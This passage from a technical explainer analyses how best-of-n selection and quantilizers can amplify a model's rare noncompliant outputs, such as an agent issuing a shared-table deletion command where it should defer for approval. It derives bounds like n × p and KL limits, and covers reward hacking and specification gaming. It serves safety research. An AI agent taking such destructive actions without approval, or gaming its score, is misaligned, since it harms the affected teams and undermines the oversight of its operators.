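Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores would have this effect. Suppose the safety judge mistakes a deletion command for a borderline case and scores it 0.5. If the command's helpfulness is 0.9, its reward is 0.45, which beats the 0.4 earned by a perfectly safe deferral with a helpfulness of 0.4. A judge that gave zero to nine in ten such commands and 0.5 to the tenth would produce the third row of the table.

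### Checks that count a deferral as a failure

A task-completion check leaves less room for judgment. If the job's only test checks that the database table is gone, every deferral fails and every working command passes. The selector then behaves as in the top row of the table. The developer may have written the test long before anyone thought about approval.

Adding a test that checks whether the other teams' queries still run can reverse this, because the command fails it and the deferral passes. With one pass each, the two tie, and a random choice among tied outputs leaves the share at 1%. If the developer makes the second test mandatory, the command ranks last. Without that test, a better-written deferral doesn't score higher, because the suite doesn't evaluate the explanation.

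The studies by Zheng and colleagues and Pasch, and the *RewardBench* items described above, concern answers to chat requests. They don't measure how a test suite ranks a deferral partway through an agent's task. They also don't include a pause for a person to approve the action, after which the same command would be compliant.

A developer can measure this for one pipeline without knowing how the selector works:

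1. Draw 10,000 outputs for the prompt with the commands disabled. At p = 1%, about 100 will be noncompliant.
2. Score all of them with the pipeline's own selector and convert the scores into ranks.
3. Average n × u^(n−1) over the noncompliant outputs and multiply by p.

The same sample gives an estimate for any n, although at n = 1,000 the estimate depends almost entirely on the roughly 70 highest-scoring outputs. When outputs have equal scores, the developer should average n × u^(n−1) over the range of ranks they share. If the check inspects the database, the developer would need a disposable copy to run the commands on.

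### When a higher score means a worse output

Noncompliance is one case of a more general problem. A selector's score, called the proxy reward, only approximates what the developer wants, called the true reward. As n grows, best-of-n selection picks outputs with higher scores, but more of those scores are high because of scoring errors. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the value most. As a result, the true reward can rise at first and then fall while the score keeps rising.

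Their toy example has an exact solution. The score is the rank u, and true quality is proportional to u^12 × (1 − u), scaled to have a maximum of 1. Quality rises until rank 12/13 (about 0.92), then falls to zero at rank 1. After selecting the best-scoring of n samples, the average true quality is proportional to n / ((n + 12)(n + 13)).

| Outputs drawn n | Average rank by score | Average true quality |
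|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.03 |

True quality is highest at 12 and 13 draws, which give the same value. By 1,000 draws, the selected output has a nearly perfect score but is much worse than a single random draw.

The number of draws at which true reward peaks depends on the selector's errors. In a more realistic test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They made the proxy agree with the true reward except among the top-scoring summaries, where they reversed the order. Even when they reversed only the top 5%, well-tuned smoothed selection achieved about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n at roughly 50 draws or more. With 50 draws, the best-scoring output falls in the top 5% about 92% of the time.

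They also trained proxy reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 preferences generated by a larger reward model, whose scores they treated as true quality. The decline was more pronounced when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong or when there was less training data. For some proxies, true quality fell from the first extra draw, so the best n was 1. There is therefore no standard number of draws at which selection becomes harmful. The proxies had only 44 million parameters, so their error patterns may not carry over to the 8-billion-parameter reward models in common use.

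For other proxies, true quality fell or stayed flat and then rose again at large n. Khalaf and colleagues prove a theorem, stated for any bounded measure of true quality, that quality has at most one turning point as n changes. The theorem also requires that quality change direction at most once from the lowest rank to the highest. Suppose quality is 0.2 in the bottom half of the ranks, 0.7 from there to rank 0.9, 0.3 up to 0.99 and 0.8 in the top 1%. The average after selection then rises to 0.55 at four draws, falls to 0.44 at about 22, and reaches 0.62 at 100. A developer who stopped at the first peak would miss the better result at 100 draws, and testing only 1 and 100 draws would miss the dip.

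Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already described the basic pattern in 2023 for both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. Later studies found that combining several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

### Choosing n, or choosing less sharply

Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds the n at which true quality peaks. It needs a sample of outputs with both proxy scores and true scores, which may come from a stronger but more expensive judge. It converts the proxy scores into ranks and solves this equation for n, where r(u) is the true quality at rank u:

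∫ r(u) × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0

The factor 1 + n ln u is negative below the rank e^(−1/n), which is 0.94 at n = 16, and positive above it. Raising n slightly therefore moves probability from the lower ranks to the higher ones. At the solution, the two effects on true quality cancel. In the toy example, the solution is n = 12.5, which the algorithm rounds to a whole number.

The same approach can tune how sharply a program selects. For the smoothed version of best-of-n described earlier, the algorithm keeps n fixed and adjusts λ until true quality and score are, on average, uncorrelated among the candidates, each weighted by its chance of selection. A third method, Best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Its only setting is the average number of draws. If scores are uniformly distributed, its divergence is within 0.007 nats of the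 lowest possible for the same average score.

Aminian and colleagues proved limits on the shortfall for both plain and smoothed best-of-n. The limit for plain best-of-n depends on the selector's largest error on any output, while the limit for the smoothed version depends on an average that gives large errors extra weight, so the limits can favor smoothing. For a fixed n, their analysis implies a best degree of smoothing, but it doesn't determine which n to use.

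These remedies maximize average true quality, so they protect refusals only to the extent that true quality favors them. Suppose the selector always ranks the deletion command above every deferral, a deferral's true quality equals its rank, and the command's true quality is 0. With n draws, the average quality is then n/(n + 1) × 0.99^(n+1), which is highest at nine or ten draws. At that n, the pipeline issues the command about 9% of the time, compared with 1% for a single draw.

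The algorithm allows this because better deferrals on the other draws outweigh the loss. A single draw would be best only if the true score counted a deletion as a loss about 16 times as large as the value of a perfect deferral. The developer has to add that penalty, and a true score that comes from another judge of usefulness won't include it.

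## Does the quantilizer guarantee protect refusals under best-of-n selection?

To build a score that protects refusals, a developer has to know in advance that deletions are harmful, and roughly how harmful. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed a design called a quantilizer to limit harms that nobody has specified. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. If it searches for the most profitable strategy, it may find one that crashes the market. A quantilizer instead picks at random among the most profitable strategies, weighted by a trusted base distribution, such as how likely a person would be to choose each one. If people very rarely crash the market for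 profit, a quantilizer will rarely do so either.

Taylor's theorem limits how often a quantilizer produces outputs that its base model rarely produces, and the same bound applies to best-of-n selection. The bound gives refusals substantial protection only if the program draws far fewer than 1/p outputs, where p is the probability that a single output is a non-refusal.

### The bound on hidden costs

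A q-quantilizer ranks the possible actions by score, takes the best ones until their base probabilities add up to q, and draws one of them in proportion to the probability it contributed. Suppose a model has four possible outputs, with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% from the lowest score to the highest, and q is 10%. The best output contributes 5 of the 10 percentage points and the second-best contributes the other 5, so the quantilizer returns each half the time. This makes the best output ten times as likely as before and the second-best 3.3 times as likely.

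No output can become more than 1/q times as likely. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states this as a lemma and derives Taylor's guarantee from it. The argument is short:

1. Let D(a) be the base probability of an action a, Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it, and c(a) a cost that the score leaves out. Nobody needs to know c, but it must never be negative.
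2. For every action, Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Multiplying both sides by c(a) preserves the inequality, because c(a) isn't negative.
3. Adding up over all actions gives the expected cost on each side:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

An agent that draws from the top 10% does at most ten times as much harm, on average, as one that follows the base distribution, and drawing from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much. The proof doesn't depend on the score, so the bound holds even if the developer chose the score badly.

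To apply this to refusals, let the cost be 1 for a noncompliant output and 0 for any other. The expected cost is then the chance of a noncompliant output, which is p under the base distribution and at most p/q under the quantilizer.

Step 2 fails if costs can be negative, meaning that some actions have hidden benefits. Suppose half of the actions do 1 unit of hidden good, the other half do 1 unit of hidden harm, and the score favors the harmful half. The base distribution has an expected cost of 0, so the bound is also 0, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 has an expected cost of 1. Taylor showed that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad.

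Carey extends the theorem to allow hidden benefits, or negative costs, of at most B per action. This raises the limit on the quantilizer's hidden loss by B × (1 − q)/q, which is 99 units if B is 1 and q is 0.01. If hidden benefits and losses have no limit, only following the base distribution exactly gives any guarantee. This isn't a problem for refusals, because a cost of 0 or 1 is never negative, but it would be if the developer wanted to bound the total consequences of the pipeline's actions.

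### Why no other rule beats it

Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected score of any rule whose expected cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's for every non-negative cost function.

- Suppose that some rule makes one action more than 1/q times as likely as before. If that action happens to be the only costly one, the rule's expected cost is more than 1/q times the base cost. The rule therefore breaks the limit.
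- So every rule that respects the limit has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/q for every action.
- Under that cap, the way to get the highest expected score is to give the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the total reaches 1. This is the definition of a quantilizer.

The theorem assumes the worst case, in which the cost falls on exactly the actions the rule favors most. A developer who knows something about the costs can do better, for instance by discarding every output that contains a deletion command before scoring the rest.

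The guarantee also doesn't fix the value of q. In Carey's framework, the guaranteed performance is the expected score minus k/q, where k is the average hidden loss under the base distribution. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one output in 10,000 does 50 units of hidden damage, which makes k 0.005.

| q | Expected score | Largest expected hidden loss | Guaranteed performance |
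|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single ordinary draw) | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 5 | −4.0 |

The top 10% is the best choice in this example, and the top 1% has no better guarantee than a single ordinary draw. The score can improve by at most 0.5 in total, but the limit on the hidden loss grows tenfold with every row.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, strike a similar balance for an agent that sometimes sees false rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1. If at most 0.1% of the situations it can visit show a false reward, the agent should pick at random among those that show at least 0.968. If at least 3.2% of all situations show that much, at most about 3.2% of the ones it picks from show a false reward. Even if the true reward in those is 0, the average true reward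 is at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94. An agent that always chose the highest reward it saw could end up in a situation whose true reward is 0.

### Best-of-n selection has the same cap

Best-of-n selection also can't make any output more than n times as likely as it is in a single sample. Taylor's cost bound depends only on this cap, so it holds for best-of-n with q = 1/n. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends best-of-n as a simpler method that is "almost as good".

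With n = 100, the quantilizer makes every output in the top 1% 100 times as likely and never returns any other. Best-of-100 also makes the very best output 100 times as likely, but its likelihood ratio falls smoothly with rank, to 61 at rank 0.995, 37 at 0.99, 13.5 at 0.98 and 0.6 at 0.95. About 37% of the outputs it returns come from below the top 1%.

The quantilizer's mean rank is 1 − 1/(2n), the midpoint of the top 1/n, and best-of-n's is n/(n + 1). Every output the quantilizer returns has a likelihood ratio of n, so its KL divergence is ln n. The divergence for best-of-n is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n.

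| n | Cap for both | Mean rank, quantilizer | Mean rank, best-of-n | KL divergence, quantilizer | KL divergence, best-of-n (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.875 | 0.800 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.969 | 0.941 | 2.77 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.995 | 0.990 | 4.61 | 3.62 |

The quantilizer gets higher scores than best-of-n for the same cap, as Taylor's theorem requires, but lower scores for the same KL divergence. A quantilizer with the same divergence as best-of-100, 3.62 nats, would draw from the top 2.7% and have a mean rank of about 0.987, slightly below the 0.990 of best-of-100.

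Which method is safer on a given prompt depends on where the noncompliant outputs rank. If the deletion commands in the database example make up the top 1% of outputs, a 0.01-quantilizer always returns one, while best-of-100 returns one 63.4% of the time. If they rank between 0.98 and 0.99, the quantilizer never returns one, while best-of-100 does so 23% of the time.

Another commenter suggests sampling from the 85th to the 95th percentile instead of the top 10%, to avoid the most extreme actions. That would exclude the commands if they were all in the top 5%. But the cap would still be 10, since it depends only on the width of the band, and commands between the 90th and 91st percentiles would still become ten times as likely.

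### A retry loop is a quantilizer

The comment that recommends best-of-n also describes how to build a quantilizer from a language model. The method estimates the score that marks the top q fraction of outputs, then samples repeatedly, with no cap on retries, until an output passes that score.

The uncapped loop in the database example returns only commands, in their usual proportions, and commands are the top 1% of outputs. The loop is therefore a 0.01-quantilizer, and Taylor's results about quantilizers, including optimality, apply to it. The guarantee lets any output become at most 100 times as likely, so the probability of issuing a command can rise from 1% to 100%. The loop reaches that limit, since it issues a command every time.

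Taylor's proof doesn't show that every quantilizer is safe. It only limits how much more likely an event can become than under the base distribution. A limit of a hundredfold gives no protection against an event that already happens once in a hundred draws, because it allows the probability to reach 1.

### The KL divergence can't replace the cap

For best-of-4, the KL limit gave a looser bound than the cap, and the difference is much larger when p is tiny. If p is one in a million, the cap limits the noncompliant share under best-of-100 to 0.01%. If a developer knows only that the KL divergence is at most 3.62 nats, the limit for best-of-100, the share could be as high as about 31%.

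To find that figure, let s be the noncompliant share after selection. The smallest divergence that produces it is

s × ln(s/p) + (1 − s) × ln((1 − s)/(1 − p))

For p = 0.000001, ln(1/p) is 13.8, so moving 31% of the probability to noncompliant outputs adds about 0.31 × 13.8 = 4.3 nats to the divergence. The remaining terms bring the total down to roughly 3.6. As p shrinks, the divergence grows only in proportion to ln(1/p), whereas the cap shrinks in proportion to p.

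| Per-sample rate p | Highest share under a cap of 100 | Highest share under a limit of 3.62 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 87% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 47% |
| one in a million | 0.01% | 31% |
| one in a billion | 0.00001% | 20% |

Better safety training lowers p, which moves a prompt down the table. Each tenfold reduction in p cuts the worst case tenfold under the cap, but under the divergence limit, reducing p from 1% to one in a billion lowers the worst case only from 87% to 20%.

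Developers usually report the divergence as an average over prompts, which also hides large changes on individual prompts. If a model's probability of breaking the policy on one prompt rose from one in a million to 1, the divergence on that prompt would be 13.8 nats. If its behavior on 99 other prompts stayed the same, the average would be 0.14 nats.

The table compares the worst distribution that each limit allows. Best-of-100 itself stays far below 31% at this p because of its cap.

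### The limit at n = 1/p

The bound of n × p on the noncompliant share reaches 1 at n = 1/p, or 100 draws in the database example, and no longer limits that share. The retry loop already succeeds 63% of the time at 100 draws, so the bound isn't overly pessimistic.

If each draw has probability p of being noncompliant, a developer who can tolerate a noncompliant share of S can safely draw up to S/p outputs. With p at one in a million and S at 0.1%, the developer can use best-of-1,000 with any reward model, test suite or judge, even one that nobody has checked for a preference against refusals. With p at 1% and the same tolerance, the developer can't safely use any selection, because even a single draw is noncompliant ten times as often as the developer can tolerate.

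If the model defers on all m test draws, p is at most about 3/m, so the cap limits the command's share after best-of-n selection to about 3n/m. With 10,000 test draws and best-of-16, that limit is about 0.5%. The developer can calculate it before choosing a selector, and it still holds if someone later replaces the reward model.

The test has to sample from the same distribution as the pipeline. In the simplified database example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 raised p from 1% to about 9%, and the limit for best-of-4 from 4% to about 36%. Correction messages added after each failed attempt also move the draws away from the distribution the developer tested.

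### Selecting at every step

A single best-of-n selection can make an output at most n times as likely. If a pipeline selects separately at each of T steps, a particular sequence of outputs can become up to n^T times as likely. With four draws at each of ten steps, that limit is about a million.

In the example of the five shared tables, a single run without retries drops all five once in ten billion runs. A developer could add best-of-10 selection in two ways:

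- The program runs the whole job ten times without executing anything and keeps the best complete run. The chance of dropping all five tables is at most ten times as high, or one in a billion.
- The program draws ten outputs at each step and keeps the best before going on. With a check that looks for a command, each step succeeds 9.56% of the time, and all five succeed about eight times in a million. That is 80,000 times the base rate, close to the cap of 10^5.

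The KL divergence gives hardly any warning of the difference. Each step adds 0.134 nats, so selecting at all five adds up to 0.67.

Whether the multi-step cap matters depends on how the costs combine. If each lost table does the same damage on its own, the expected damage is the sum over the steps, and it grows at most tenfold as long as p stays at 1% whatever happened earlier. The expected number of tables lost rises from 0.05 to 0.48. But suppose a table disappears only if the agent makes five separate changes, each of which the policy permits, so the model has no request to refuse. If the model makes each change in 10% of draws, it makes all five once in 100,000 runs. Best-of-4 at every step can raise the chance of each change to 34% and the chance of all five to 0.48%, which is 481 times as high.

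Taylor had already found that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and a commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* warns that correlations between separate episodes, such as days of stock trading, can multiply the harm. One repair is to limit how much more often the agent reaches each situation over a whole run than it would under the base policy, instead of limiting each choice. If the task has a short list of possible situations with known odds of moving between them, a computer can efficiently find the best policy under such a limit. A pipeline built on a language model has no such list, but its developer can still select once, among complete runs, if the steps can run in a sandbox first.

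### Is the base distribution safe enough to multiply?

The guarantee is only as good as the distribution it starts from. Writers on quantilizers usually propose a distribution that imitates people, and one commenter suggests using a language model before any reinforcement learning to model what people would do. This is probably the wrong choice for refusals, because a model without safety training may carry out the deletion on 40% of draws, and best-of-2 could then do it 64% of the time. The safety-trained model's distribution is the one to trust, and only on prompts where someone has measured a low p.

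Using an arbitrary base distribution is worse. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) considers a quantilizer whose base distribution gives every outcome the same probability. For most ways of scoring outcomes, this quantilizer is at least as likely to end up in a larger set of options as in a smaller one. Maximizers show the same tendency, which the paper calls seeking power. Randomizing over the top outcomes doesn't prevent it if the base distribution doesn't already give bad outcomes a low probability.

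A distribution can also be too narrow. If a model of human behavior predicts one action with near certainty, a quantilizer has almost nothing to choose from. Likewise, if a model defers in nearly identical words each time, its refusals are safe but selection brings no benefit.

A commenter worried that a very capable system might write thousands of trivial variations of one dangerous action, which would fill the top of the ranking. The cap still limits the chance of selecting any of them, as long as the variations come from the base distribution. A thousand versions of the deletion command, each with a probability of 0.001%, have a total probability of 1%, so best-of-4 returns one of them at most 4% of the time. If a separate program wrote the list of candidates, the cap would be relative to that program's output and would be useless to the developer.

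### When only costly outputs score well

A quantilizer works best when many actions score well and few of those are harmful. It fails when only harmful actions score well, as in a pipeline that checks only whether the table is gone. No value of q helps in that case, because every high-scoring output is noncompliant.

One could instead let the agent choose at random among all actions whose score is within, say, 10% of the best possible score. This avoids including many mediocre actions, which an ordinary quantilizer may do if q is large. But it removes the quantilizer's cap on how much more likely an action can become. If commands score 1 and deferrals score 0, only commands come within 10% of the best score, so the agent always picks a command, however rare commands are.

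A developer shouldn't expect a selection rule to make up for a bad score, but Taylor's guarantee was attractive because it holds even for bad scores. It holds here too, since non-refusals make up at most n × p of the selected responses, where p is the chance that a single sample is a non-refusal. The bound is only useful if the developer chooses n small enough that n × p is well below 1.

### A few bits of choice

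Some critics see the quantilizer as an ordinary maximizer limited to a short output. Specifying which of 1,024 random draws was picked takes only 10 bits. They argue that a perfect optimizer limited to slightly more than 10 bits of output would do about as well at any goal, if it could use those bits to name a strategy. Since a short output can name a dangerous strategy, this limit doesn't seem to make the optimizer safe.

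The argument is mostly right about performance, and it is useful for thinking about the n × p threshold. An output with a probability of 1% takes 6.6 bits to single out, and one with a probability of one in a million takes 20. Best-of-100 provides 6.6 bits, which is just enough for the 1% output and far too little for the one-in-a-million output.

How easily the dangerous output can be selected depends on the code that turns messages into strategies. If the base distribution is over random computer programs, short programs are common and some of them are dangerous. A safety-trained model assigns probabilities differently. The deletion command may be only a few characters long, but if the model writes it once in a billion draws, selecting it takes about 30 bits. The objection is another reason to distrust a base distribution that nobody has trained to avoid the harm.

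### What the limit costs

Limiting how much selection can amplify rare bad outputs also limits how much it can amplify rare good ones. If the model's noncompliance rate p is 0.1% and the developer accepts a noncompliant share of 1%, the program can draw at most ten outputs. A correct bug fix that the model finds once in 1,000 draws then turns up only about 1% of the time. The gains that Brown and colleagues measured for Pythia-160M took 10,000 attempts per problem, so no method with a small cap could have produced them.

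Carey tested the trade-off on three simple games, using recorded human play as the base distribution. In each game, the score given to the program was a poor proxy for the real goal. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to move forward, the score rewarded leaning. In Video Pinball, it rewarded trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer had decided to forbid. Carey trained networks to imitate only the top-scoring games and compared them with imitation of all the games and with reinforcement learning on the flawed score.

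The quantilizers beat reinforcement learning on the real aim in all three games, but only one, in Hopper with q at 0.01, did substantially better than plain imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, although Video Pinball was the only game where Taylor's guarantee applied. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines" is therefore too strong. Lack of data may explain some of this, since the top 1% of 380 recorded pinball games is about four games, compared with 38 for Hopper. Carey also points out that a trained network only approximates the quantilizer, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it.

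LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of posts on the subject, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Best-of-n selection with a small n is practical, and developers already use it, but most of them lack a reason to keep n small. Taylor's paper also covers "targeted-impact" quantilization, in which the designer specifies a restricted domain where the agent must have low impact. A pipeline could do something similar by allowing hundreds of draws for writing a query but only one or two for any step that can delete shared data.

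### Training with a KL penalty

Developers also train models with a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference model, partly because outputs degenerate without it. Some writers on alignment see this as accidental quantilization, but the resemblance holds only when scores have a limited range, say from 0 to R. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training then multiplies each output's probability in proportion to e^(score/λ), so no output becomes more than e^(R/λ) times as likely. Smoothed best-of-n with unlimited draws has the same limit.

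That cap can be very loose. For a one-in-a-million output to become 31% of a model's answers, which takes about 3.6 nats of divergence on that prompt, e^(R/λ) has to be about 440,000. A commenter on the LessWrong post also notes that common training algorithms have trouble reaching the best trade-off between reward and divergence, so the ideal formula may not describe the trained model.

Adding the penalty to the score in a different way removes the cap. Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) considers an agent that picks the single action with the highest sum of score and log-probability. This agent always takes the same action. If the base distribution gave that action a probability of one in a million, the agent makes it a million times as likely, so the hidden harm has no useful limit.

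The reference model also has to stay the same across rounds of training. Suppose each round caps an output's probability at 10 times its probability under the reference model. If every round uses the original safety-trained model as its reference, an output with an original probability of one in a million never exceeds 0.001%, however many rounds there are. If each round uses the model from the round before, the caps multiply. After five rounds the limit is 100,000 times the original probability, and the same output could make up 10% of the model's answers.
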